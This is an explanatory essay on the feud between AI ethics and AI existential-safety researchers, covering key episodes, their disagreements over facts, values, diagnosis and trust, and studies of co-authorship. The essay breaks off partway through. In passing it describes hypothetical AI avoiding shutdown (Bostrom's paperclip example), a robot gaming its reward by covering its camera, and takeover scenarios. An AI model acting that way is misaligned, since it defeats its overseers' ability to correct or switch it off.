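# The rivalry between AI ethics and AI existential safety researchers, and its effect on research

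## The two communities and how they fell out

AI ethics and AI safety are two research communities that study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers in AI ethics study the harm that systems already in use do to people. Examples include a face-analysis program that fails on dark-skinned women and a lender's software that rejects people for reasons nobody can explain. Researchers in AI safety study how advanced systems could cause a catastrophe, including by escaping human control. The worst outcomes they consider fall under existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

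Most people in AI ethics and AI safety think that companies deploy AI too carelessly and that governments should step in, but the two communities have spent years attacking each other in public. Many in AI ethics think that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, and many in AI safety think that dismissing the subject is reckless. They argue on social media, at conferences, in preprints and through public wagers, according to *Measuring the Machine* (2026).

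The two communities' terminology also causes confusion. "AI safety" once covered practical matters such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing, according to ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia*, a guide to the factions. By mid-2024 the phrase had become like "election integrity" in American politics, something everyone supported but defined differently, according to Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024). Some people call the safety community "alignment", after the problem of getting an AI system to do what people want, while others count alignment as a third camp. Safety researchers use "existential" to refer to extinction, but ethics researchers also use it for threats to the existence of a particular person or community, according to the glossary in *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023).

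### AI ethics

The ethics community grew out of work on algorithmic bias and fairness, critical theory, and science and technology studies, which examines how societies shape their science and technology. Its researchers tend to ask whom a system fails, where its data came from, who labelled that data and how much they were paid, and what people can do when the system makes a mistake about them.

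Two early findings illustrate the style of AI ethics research. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program that scores defendants in US courts on how likely they are to reoffend, wrongly flagged black defendants as high risk almost twice as often as white ones. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from their face, using photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs' error rates were at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and as high as 34.7% for darker-skinned women.

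Buolamwini and Gebru presented that study at the first meeting of what is now the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), the community's main venue. The AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) began the same year. Small institutes do much of the community's other work. Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker founded the AI Now Institute in New York in 2017 to study the social consequences of AI. Gebru co-founded Black in AI, which promotes black employment and leadership in the field, and later set up the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). Fortune (2022) reported that DAIR's researchers start from the places and people most likely to be harmed. DAIR opened with $3.7 million from charitable foundations, including Ford and MacArthur. The institutes have close ties. Before the India AI Impact Summit of 2026, for example, the AI Now Institute and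 two partners published a series of interviews, including one with Gebru, meant to offer alternatives to the dominant account of AI.

### AI safety

The idea behind AI safety is older than the community. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people who start a machine they cannot easily interfere with afterwards had better be sure they gave it the purpose they really wanted. Bristow and colleagues trace the community back to mid-century control theory of this kind. They add that a shared wish to reduce existential risk, rather than a common academic discipline, brought most of its present members together.

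Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer, did more than anyone to bring the existential safety community together. He co-founded a research institute on the subject in 2000 and in 2009 started LessWrong, a web forum where much of the community still publishes. In *A guide to the AI tribes*, Justen notes the irony that Yudkowsky, who did most to warn the world about extinction by AI, also helped to launch Google DeepMind, now one of the leading AI companies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the argument to a wide readership with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In 2016 a group from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley gave machine-learning researchers a version they could work on, in a preprint called *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Its running example was a cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase because nobody told it that vases matter, or switch off its own camera if its reward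 depends on seeing no mess. The lead author, Dario Amodei, later co-founded the AI company Anthropic.

Existential safety researchers typically ask technical questions, such as how a person can supervise a system that knows more than they do, or whether a model can behave well in tests and badly afterwards. They publish their work mostly as preprints, on company websites and on forums, though some of it appears at the large machine-learning conferences.

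Money comes from two main sources. One is philanthropy with ties to effective altruism, a movement whose followers try to work out how to do the most good with the means they have. Many of them also believe in longtermism, loosely the view that a person in the far future counts morally as much as a person alive today. The largest such funder is Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, which mainly spends the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It also funds the centre for AI journalism where Justen worked while writing the guide, and Justen discloses this at the top of the guide. The other source is AI companies, which employ many of the field's best-known researchers.

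Ethics researchers have worked for AI companies too. The quarrel's history begins with two of them.

### The paper and the dismissals at Google

In 2020 Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team. With Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and others, they wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), a paper about large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text to predict the next word. They asked how big such models should get and recommended that developers weigh the environmental and financial costs first, that developers choose and document their training data instead of taking in everything on the web, and that the field look for alternatives to ever larger models. The "parrot" in the title is a program that strings words together by probability without regard to their meaning.

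Google's managers asked for the paper to be withdrawn, or at least for the names of Google staff to be taken off it. Gebru set out conditions for staying, and in December 2020 the company replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru calls this a firing, and thousands of Google employees and outside academics signed a letter of protest. In February 2021 Google also dismissed Mitchell, who had been searching company email for evidence of how managers had treated Gebru. Google said it dismissed her for moving files out of the company. The paper appeared at FAccT in March 2021 with four names on it, the last of them "Shmargaret Shmitchell", a pseudonym for Mitchell.

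AI safety researchers had no part in this dispute, which was between the ethics researchers and their employer over a product line. But it explains much of the anger that followed. Two well-known researchers had lost their jobs after warning about the present harms of language models, and two years later executives of the companies that built such models received respectful front-page coverage for warning about future harms.

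### The pause letter, March 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT had made the technology famous. Later that month the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk, published an open letter calling on all laboratories to stop training any system more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. According to the text in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), the signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not agree. More than a thousand researchers and technology leaders signed, including Elon Musk.

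The letter opened with the claim that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" threatens society and humanity, and the first work cited in support was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. That paper warns readers against seeing understanding in language models where there is none, and it does not credit them with human-competitive intelligence. Mitchell, by then at the AI company Hugging Face, told a reporter that the letter took questionable ideas for granted and set priorities that suited the institute's supporters. Mitchell added that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reports that Gebru and Bender attacked the letter on Twitter. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that citing someone claims their support only for a single sentence.

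On 31 March the four authors published a joint reply. They wrote that the harms of AI are real and present, and that they result from what people and corporations do with automated systems. They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices.

The institute's funding and the letter's signatures made matters worse. Musk's foundation had given the institute about €3.5 million in 2021, more than any other donor it listed, and several signatures were fake, including those of Meta's chief AI scientist Yann LeCun and of Xi Jinping, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. The safety community was also divided over the letter. Yudkowsky thought it too weak, and wrote in *Time* that the danger might require destroying "a rogue datacenter by airstrike". The people running the biggest commercial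 projects, at OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, had not signed it, as Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) noted that week.

### The extinction statement, May 2023

Two months later, many of them signed a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published on 30 May 2023. It began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and put the danger in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signatories that day, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Amodei of Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton, whose research had made the systems possible. The statement contained no demand to stop anything, which probably explains why executives who had avoided the March letter found it easy to sign.

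Critics in AI ethics saw this as confirming the pattern. That June, *Nature* ran an editorial whose headline called for people to stop talking about tomorrow's doomsday while AI poses risks today. Its editors reported that many of the researchers and ethicists who had spoken to *Nature* were frustrated, and that one complaint was that a homogeneous group of executives and technologists had come to dominate the conversation. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres went further and attacked the intellectual origins of AI safety. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for a set of overlapping ideologies, including effective altruism and longtermism, that they regard as dangerous. *Prospect* reported that the investor Marc Andreessen, whom they would count as an adherent, cheerfully adopted the label.

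However, not all the signatories of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* fit neatly into one community or the other. Marian Croak, the vice-president whom Google had put in charge of responsible AI in the same week that it dismissed Mitchell, signed it. So did Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher who studies both the ethics of language models and existential risk. The climate campaigner Bill McKibben and Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, also signed.

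### The dispute of September 2026

The argument never stopped, but it returned to the news in 2026. In May, Bender told the BBC that AI companies' warnings were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" and distracted from environmental damage and exploited labour (Tech Policy Lab, *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*, 2026).

Jacob Coxon, who had worked for about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, set off the dispute in September. Coxon became famous with a thread about what people inside those companies think, and then told the television presenter Anderson Cooper that the human species might not be here in five years. *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026), published on 10 September, defended Coxon against false stories about how long Coxon had worked at the companies and against the charge, made without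 real evidence, that Coxon was a Democratic operative. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, also thought it useful to learn what the laboratories' staff believe. But Marcus rejected the forecast, arguing that AI is already doing harm and carries many real risks, and that constant attention to fantasies about the end of the world has made things worse.

Four days later, the columnist Natasha Lennard renewed the 2023 accusation from the left. In *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026), she objected that the choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves out data centres and AI weapons, and that executives are getting incredibly rich in the meantime. Gebru told *Wired* the same month that talk of doom is meant to distract, and safety researchers responded publicly. Several of the people involved were the same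 as at the time of the pause letter, three and a half years earlier.

### Why two camps are too few

This account has so far described two sides because the participants often do. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas call the division a false binary. They grant that the stereotypes have some basis, since the communities come from different disciplines, have different habits and in many cases have hardly dealt with each other. But the two overlap and disagree internally. Both worry about competitive pressure between companies and about design flaws that will be hard to reverse, and they support many of the same policies.

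Opinions also differ on many questions, including whether machines will soon do most economically useful work, whether anyone can quantify intelligence, and whether developers should release powerful models for anyone to download. A person's view on one of these questions is an imperfect guide to their views on the others. When people lose sight of this, opinions are squeezed into mutually exclusive groups. Bristow and colleagues, in the short version they published at AIES in 2024, call this "sorting", a term from political science. Scholars of conflict regard it as a warning sign that a dispute will turn destructive.

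They rely heavily on press articles, blogs and social media posts, and they say they know of no comprehensive map of opinion. They establish that many people fit neither stereotype, but their material cannot show how many, or whether the two communities are moving closer together or further apart.

Other observers count more than two sides, though they disagree on how many. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) adds a third group, whose members see AI mainly in terms of profit and national security. *The "public debate" about AI is confusing for the general public*, a forum post, also counts three sides, but its "pragmatists", who worry most about AI and power, include Gebru, Crawford, Marcus and Klon Kitchen, a national-security analyst from the American right, few of whom would expect to be grouped together. NPR's September 2026 guide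 also lists several factions.

The biggest group outside both communities is probably the accelerationists, who think that AI is moving too slowly and that regulation is the main threat. They dismiss both sides, and Andreessen's 2023 manifesto listed "existential risk" and "tech ethics" among its enemy ideas. In Washington, accelerationists have borrowed the ethics community's usual charge against the safety community. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* reports that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the notion of imminent human-level AI "a distraction". He concluded that the government could worry less.

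Qureshi (2026), introducing an interview with the journalist Jasmine Sun, describes "AI populists", members of the public who see AI as one more way for corporate elites to concentrate power. They have mostly protested and voted against data centres, but someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house, and someone else shot at the home of a politician who had backed a data centre. AI populists do not divide along party lines either. Justen points out that Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren ended up on the same side of an AI bill.

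Marcus is perhaps the best example of someone who doesn't fit into either camp. He signed the pause letter in 2023, criticized extinction talk in 2026, and advocated strict regulation throughout. Still, the division is strong enough to affect how people behave. Bristow and colleagues had help from researchers in both communities but named none of them in their acknowledgements because the topic was sensitive. They withheld some of their references for the same reason, in part to protect the individuals concerned.

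## What the two sides disagree about

AI ethics and AI safety researchers disagree about facts, values, diagnosis and trust, and people often shift between these mid-argument without noticing. The factual disagreement is about how capable AI is and will become. The disagreement about values is over how to weigh future people, and severe but uncertain harms, against injustice today. The two sides also disagree about whether the root problem is a technical failure of control or an abuse of power by companies. Trust concerns what each side believes about the other's motives.

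These disagreements are worth separating because they need different remedies. Researchers can settle a dispute over error rates by measuring them, but they can't measure how much a person born in 2300 counts, so that question has to go to moral argument and, in the end, politics. When people disagree about what causes a problem, they can often try both solutions at once. More evidence does little good when each side suspects the other of bad faith, because neither believes what the other produces.

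### Facts: what AI can do and will do

Much of the factual dispute is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do all the mental work that people can. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart point out in *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) that the term has no agreed definition. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) argues that talk of AGI has caused controversy instead of creating shared goals.

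The boldest forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the group predicts that within two to ten years AI will enter a loop of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do AI research and produce better AI systems, which then do the research faster. If the group is right, the limits of today's systems are a poor guide to what systems will be able to do in a few years.

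Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are the best-known opponents of this forecast. Narayanan co-wrote a standard textbook on fairness in machine learning, so he comes from the ethics side. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed nearly everything but remained tools. They think people can and should stay in control of AI, and that this requires no drastic policy. They offer this view as a description of current AI, a prediction about its future and a prescription for how to treat it. This makes it harder to argue with, because the prediction could fail while the description remained accurate.

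The main disagreement is about where the last stretch of progress toward AGI will happen. The AI 2027 group thinks AI can get there mostly inside the laboratory. Narayanan expects AGI to take longer and to arrive only after people have used AI extensively in the real world, according to a commenter in *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer?*, a forum discussion of the essay *AI as Normal Technology*. In their newsletter of the same name, Narayanan and Kapoor explain why they find it so hard to reach a middle ground, and remark that people committed to one worldview struggle to understand another.

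Safety researchers often make the cruder charge that ethics researchers deny what AI can do. The charge has some basis. In Duran's *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)* (November 2026), Gebru said she keeps having to tell journalists that "magical machine gods don't exist". In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (October 2026), she described AI companies' products as "faulty, unreliable systems". The comparison of language models to parrots has been a poor guide to what they would be able to do.

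An AI system can be both faulty and capable. It can solve a hard problem and then fail at an easy one, and a person whose benefits it wrongly cut off has good reason to care more about the failure. Gebru also makes a fair point that the burden of proof lies with those who predict machine gods. When journalists ask how she knows that there are none, she answers that she is not the person they should be asking. Much of AI ethics also depends on AI working, since surveillance systems, for example, are more worrying when they can recognise people.

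### Values: who counts, and for how much

In 2015 Gebru asked Elon Musk whether climate change wasn't the real existential risk. Musk said no, because climate change would not kill every human but AI could. Gebru told this story to Duran as an example of how billionaires think, but Musk's answer also contains a moral claim, that killing everyone is different in kind from killing a great many people.

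Émile Torres has criticized longtermism for years. Torres argues that if AI caused human extinction, longtermists would consider the loss of trillions of future people worse than the deaths of the eight billion alive today. Torres then asks, if longtermists believe that creating a paradise justifies any means, what they could rule out.

The most careful reply, Ozy Brennan's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, notes that ordinary morality already counts future people, since most victims of climate change have yet to be born, and that the big effective altruist funders support both causes that help people now and causes that might help people later. Philosophers do debate whether a minute chance of saving an enormous future could justify killing someone, but most of them treat that conclusion as a paradox to escape. Brennan concedes that they have no principled place to stop following such reasoning,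 which grants much of what Torres's argument needs. Followers of these movements talk about "getting off the crazy train" at some point, and get uncomfortable when asked how they chose that point.

Brennan mainly argues that the philosophy hardly matters here because the two sides disagree about facts. Some arithmetic supports this. If AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone alive, the expected toll is 80 million living people, and one can be appalled by that without considering future generations. If the chance is one in a billion, the expected toll is eight, and only the trillions of people not yet born could make it a priority. Longtermism therefore matters mainly when the probability is tiny, and Brennan says that hardly anyone worried about AI thinks it is.

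I don't think this removes values from the question, because the arithmetic itself depends on a value judgment. It treats a 1% chance of eight billion deaths as equal to 80 million certain deaths, but a person could reasonably hold that known victims have a claim that possible victims lack. A total of expected deaths also doesn't show who is harmed. Gebru and Torres argue that the race to AGI harms marginalised groups while using up those same groups' resources.

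Torres, though, is also concerned about extinction. Brennan quotes Torres's view that, at the current rate of technological development, a global catastrophe is almost certainly "a matter of when rather than if", and reports that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Yudkowsky also wants to stop AI research.

### Diagnosis: bad engineering or bad companies

The technical diagnosis starts from two ideas, which Kasirzadeh sets out in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). The orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence and goals are independent, so a very intelligent system could have any goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that almost any goal gives a system reason to seek resources and avoid being switched off. In Bostrom's example, a superintelligence told to make paperclips kills people because they might switch it off and because their bodies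 contain useful atoms. Nobody in this example intends harm. The owner could be a charity, and a new owner or a heavy fine would not help if nobody knew how to build the system properly.

Ethics researchers focus on who owns AI systems. Gebru told Democracy Now! that executives market their systems as superintelligent while lobbying to police themselves, to escape liability under existing laws. According to the AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*, companies constantly claim that AGI is months or weeks away, and this claim is central to their pitch to investors. In the Tech Policy Press discussion *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?*, one critic described AGI as a story that helps people in power push forward the technology they already wanted. On this view, perfect control over AI would solve little, because a perfectly obedient system would do whatever its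 owner wanted, including surveillance.

The two diagnoses are compatible, and I think both are true. An AI system could cause harm because a good owner loses control of it or because a bad owner keeps control. The two communities disagree about which failure comes first and whether engineers or regulators should get the money and authority to deal with it.

A common complaint about AI ethics is that structural criticism leaves engineers with nothing to do. Brennan makes a version of this complaint against Torres, whose vision of the future Brennan calls "opaque at best". Torres calls for humility, attunement to nature and lower birthrates, but gives few details of how a society built on them would work. Brennan asks what would happen there to premature babies who need ventilators. The question is a fair one for Torres, but it concerns an ideal society, and most ethics researchers write about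 very different subjects.

The complaint is weak against the field as a whole. Gebru led the 2018 proposal for "datasheets", which record how a dataset was created and what it is suitable for. A year later Mitchell, Gebru and others proposed "model cards", short documents that report a model's intended uses and its performance on different groups of people. AI companies now publish much longer documents derived from the model card with their major releases, and safety researchers study them closely. Gebru and Torres also tell engineers to build well-defined systems for well-defined purposes. An engineer at an AGI company can understand that instruction, but following it would mean not building the product.

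The complaint that ethics criticism is impractical is fair when the criticism treats every technical fix as a distraction from power and offers no alternative. But some of that criticism was never meant for engineers. A call to enforce labour law, for example, is practical advice to a labour inspector. The safety side's call to "pause AI" isn't much use to an engineer either, except as a reason to stop work.

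### Trust and the TESCREAL critique

Gebru and Torres set out their suspicions in full in a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*. They use the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to enhance humans with technology. Extropians and cosmists want to spread new kinds of minds through space, and singularitarians expect a superhuman intelligence fairly soon. Rationalists, the community around Yudkowsky, try to reason better.

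As Jaiswal explains in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), a summary of the paper, Gebru and Torres trace the seven TESCREAL ideologies to eugenics. The first wave of eugenicists, starting with Francis Galton, tried to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. A second wave appeared in the 1990s, when genetic engineering seemed to offer improvement within a single generation. Gebru and Torres place transhumanism and its offshoots in this lineage. They add that the seven movements share members, a belief in both utopia and apocalypse, discriminatory attitudes (including a fixation on IQ), and billionaire backers such as Musk, Peter Thiel and Moskovitz. They grant that many people who work on AGI hold none of these beliefs, but still think the beliefs drive the race to build it. DAIR's own account, also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*, adds the accusation most relevant here, that the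 movement uses the language of "safety" to evade accountability.

Critics of the paper object most to its grouping of seven beliefs under one label. Brennan allows that the label is useful for explaining Silicon Valley to outsiders. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and Andreessen thinks delay will cause deaths, yet both assume that AI will shape the future more than almost anything else, much as Republicans and Democrats both assume that there should be elections. But Brennan thinks Torres wrongly treats everyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding them all. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, who are themselves critical of AGI talk, warn in *Unsocial Intelligence* that sceptics such as Gebru and Torres risk making their target look more uniform than it is.

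James Hughes and Eli Sennesh challenge the critics of TESCREAL from the left. In their essay *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*, they argue that each of the TESCREAL philosophies has a progressive wing that the critics ignore. They were still making this case in 2025, on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?*.

The overlap that Gebru and Torres describe is real. Most of the seven labels have fitted Yudkowsky and Bostrom at one time or another, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* discusses selecting embryos for intelligence. But the ancestry of an idea is not evidence about whether an AI system could escape control. Fairness researchers routinely use correlation and regression, which also came from Galton, and that doesn't discredit their audits. The paper's best argument doesn't depend on this history. Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can design proper tests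 for a system whose purpose hasn't been stated, and many safety researchers would agree.

Brennan is suspicious of Torres in turn, calling it "convenient" for Torres to pretend that philosophers welcome their own paradoxes. Brennan also accuses Torres of dodging the question of how anyone would enforce a moratorium without the threat of force. Brennan condemns the death threats Torres has received and denies that the movements are to blame for them.

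Gebru's current account of the companies' motives is hard to test because it fits both a company that goes public and one that doesn't. She told Duran that OpenAI and Anthropic were amplifying talk of doom because of their coming share sales and the defence contracts they want, and then that they were using the same talk as an excuse not to sell shares. The worry about machines taking over is also much older than the companies. Kasirzadeh traces it to the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863 and Alan Turing in 1950, so it did not begin as a way to promote these companies, though some executives may still repeat it for that reason.

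### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh has made the most serious attempt to show that the two communities study the same subject. She notes that people usually treat the two as separate, and cites an interview in which Hinton said his concerns "are different" from Gebru's, which he did not consider "existentially serious".

Kasirzadeh uses the term "decisive existential risk" for the usual picture, in which an abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Her alternative is "accumulative existential risk", in which many smaller disruptions gradually wear down society's ability to recover, until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. Climate change works in roughly this way, since no single emission does much.

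The two paths differ in how the damage spreads. In the decisive case, a single system affects every part of society, and each gain in resources makes it better at getting more. In the accumulative case, many systems each damage one part of society, such as the job market or the news. Damage to one part worsens the damage to others and leaves society less able to absorb the next shock.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a 2040 scenario, the "perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. By then, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and deepfakes have made public debate almost impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, governments are too busy with crises at home to respond jointly, and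 regional conflicts grow into wars.

The distinction removes one part of the disagreement, the assumption that a researcher must choose between studying present harms and studying existential risk. If Kasirzadeh is right, a study of deepfakes can be a study of both. The distinction also leads to sensible advice on governance. A government could use central control for decisive risk, on the model of nuclear non-proliferation, and also rely on many sector regulators for accumulative risk, who would pool their data as financial regulators do to spot a developing crisis.

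However, Kasirzadeh's argument leaves most of the dispute unresolved. The 2040 scenario assumes very capable AI, with systems that maintain themselves and networks of hijacked devices that act as agents, so anyone who thinks the companies exaggerate what AI can do will doubt the scenario too. The argument also makes present harms matter more because they might lead to collapse. Many ethics researchers would find that insulting, since a man wrongly jailed on a computer's advice matters whether or not civilisation falls. Kasirzadeh accepts that some social harms have no existential implications, which would give their victims the lowest priority. Nor does the argument reduce the distrust between the two sides.

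Kasirzadeh's argument that a collapse would be irreversible also has a gap. She answers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity by saying that today's world is far more connected, and cites how fast COVID-19 spread. The world recovered from COVID-19, though, so the example supports the claim that a crisis can spread quickly but not that its damage would be permanent. She leaves the thresholds for collapse to later work and calls for simulations to test the hypothesis. She has shown that the accumulative path is coherent, but its probability is still unknown.

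### One example: a risk score in court

The four kinds of disagreement are intertwined in the case of COMPAS, a program whose scores wrongly flagged black defendants as high risk almost twice as often as white ones.

On the facts there was less to dispute than it seemed. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied to ProPublica that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Both were right. In 2017 the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed why, with an equation that holds for any such test:

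$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR})$$

A program that predicts who will reoffend can be judged on three measures. Its false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders it flags, its false negative rate is the share of reoffenders it misses, and its positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who do reoffend. Suppose the positive predictive value is 60% and the false negative rate is 35% in each of two groups. If half of the first group reoffends, the program flags 43% of that group's non-reoffenders. If 40% of the second group reoffends, it flags 29% of them. As long as the two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect program cannot equalise all three measures.

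People who agree on the numbers can still disagree about values, such as whether a high-risk flag should mean the same thing for every group or whether innocent people in every group should run the same risk of being flagged. The two communities also disagree about how much this matters compared with extinction. A safety researcher might argue that extinction matters more because it is permanent, while courts can correct a bad score. An ethics researcher might answer that a correction doesn't give a defendant back the years spent in prison.

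ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS, a risk score courts use to assess defendants, counted people as reoffending if police charged them with a new crime, and police don't patrol all neighbourhoods equally. A safety researcher will recognise new charges as a flawed proxy for reoffending, the same kind of fault that leads a cleaning robot to cover its camera to avoid seeing a mess. An ethics researcher will ask who picked the proxy, who profits from the score and whether the defendant can challenge it. A court that wanted to fix COMPAS would need both kinds of researcher.

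Mutual distrust makes agreement difficult. An ethics researcher may suspect that technical fixes are meant to make an unjust tool look respectable, while a safety researcher may suspect that the critic would reject the tool however well it worked. Both suspicions are understandable, and technical improvements would not remove them.

### What the progress of 2025 and 2026 has narrowed

AI's progress has narrowed the disagreement about what current systems can do more than any other. Models now carry out long programming jobs on their own and prove new mathematical theorems, so the claim that they only produce fluent nonsense is no longer credible, though the claim that they are unreliable still stands. According to the commenter in *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer?*, Narayanan said in advance that he would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked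 out of the box in 2025 or 2026. Today's agents come much closer to that than those of early 2025, but they still fail often enough that the two sides could disagree about whether they meet his test.

Agreement on policy has grown as well, at least among those willing to talk. In November 2025 the two rival teams of forecasters published a joint article in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Kapoor and colleagues (2025) agreed that nobody has solved alignment, so safety cannot rest on training alone. They wanted to keep AI from running critical systems autonomously, make developers more transparent and subject them to independent audits, and prevent unmonitored self-improvement. Ethics researchers had been asking for transparency and accountability since well before the pause letter. The AI 2027 team also acknowledged that AI might still be failing at routine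 real-world tasks in 2029.

Shorter forecasts have also made the argument over values somewhat less heated. When safety researchers talked about the end of the century, critics could say that these researchers cared more about strangers in the future than about people today. That criticism has less force against a forecast of two to ten years, which concerns people who are already alive. Critics who call such a forecast wrong are disputing facts rather than values.

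How fast AI will improve is as contested as ever, and distrust has probably grown with the amount of money involved. When Duran asked Gebru in November 2026 how the world had reached this moment, she went back to Musk's 2015 warnings and called the present round "the same old, same old, basically, with more money".

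## How separate the two bodies of research are

Most of the quarrel has played out in interviews, open letters and newspaper columns. Research papers are a steadier record, because anyone can count who wrote with whom, where and about what. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, counted who writes papers together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, counted how often papers from one community discuss the other. Both studies found a wide gap. However, their most widely repeated claim, that the links between the two communities depend on a handful of people, is mostly not supported by the numbers in the study that made it.

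### Sorting papers into safety and ethics

Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Four are the big machine-learning conferences, five cover language processing, and the rest are FAccT, AIES and a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. They left out preprints, partly because these skip peer review and partly to avoid counting papers twice. Two of the largest conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, had not yet published their full 2025 proceedings.

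To find the relevant papers, they drew up 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords from surveys of each field. The safety list includes "reward hacking" and "existential risk", but also much more general terms such as "testing" and "validation". The ethics list includes "algorithmic bias" and "predictive policing", but also general terms such as "transparency" and "copyright". They tested the keywords on 225 papers they had labelled by hand. The safety keywords matched 90.7% of the safety papers and 41.3% of the rest, and the ethics keywords matched 80% of the ethics papers and 56% of the rest.

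Because of these false matches, a language model then read the title and abstract of each paper that had passed, and threw out those whose main subject was something else. That left 6,442. The model agreed with one human annotator on 109 of 120 test papers and with another on 113, which is good. (They give the two annotators' agreement with each other as a Cohen's kappa of 0.925. Kappa is a statistic that corrects for lucky agreement, but 0.925 is exactly 111 out of 120, so this is probably the uncorrected rate.)

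Roytburg and Miller labeled the papers using keywords. Each paper's score is the number of safety keywords it matches divided by all the keywords it matches. A paper that scores 1 is pure safety, one that scores 0 is pure ethics, and anything in between is mixed. By this measure, 2,874 papers are pure safety, 2,959 are pure ethics and only 609, or 9.5%, are mixed.

Scoring authors the same way, from all their papers together, gives a different result. Among the 4,564 authors with two or more papers in the collection, 27% are pure safety, 22% are pure ethics and 51% are mixed, meaning that their papers match keywords on both lists. Some mixed authors work on both subjects, but others are mixed only because of the keywords. Someone who has written two papers on fairness, for example, counts as mixed if one of them mentions "validation". The share who work on both subjects is therefore probably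 below 51%, but these data are not enough to estimate by how much.

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used a different language model from Roytburg and Miller's to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences, nine of which their study also covered. The two studies agree closely on which papers belong to ethics. Silva's safety category is narrower, because Roytburg and Miller also count general work on making models robust and explainable. Even under the narrower definition, only 28 of 2,182 safety papers are mainly about keeping control of AI systems, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological weapons. Most of the safety researchers in these conference data work on interpreting models, attacking them to find weaknesses, or training them to behave as intended, and few are people who argue publicly about extinction.

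### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller built a co-authorship network of the 4,564 regular authors, in which each person is a point and a line joins any two who have written a paper together. They chose co-authorship over citations because they consider citations a noisy signal of how one researcher received another's work.

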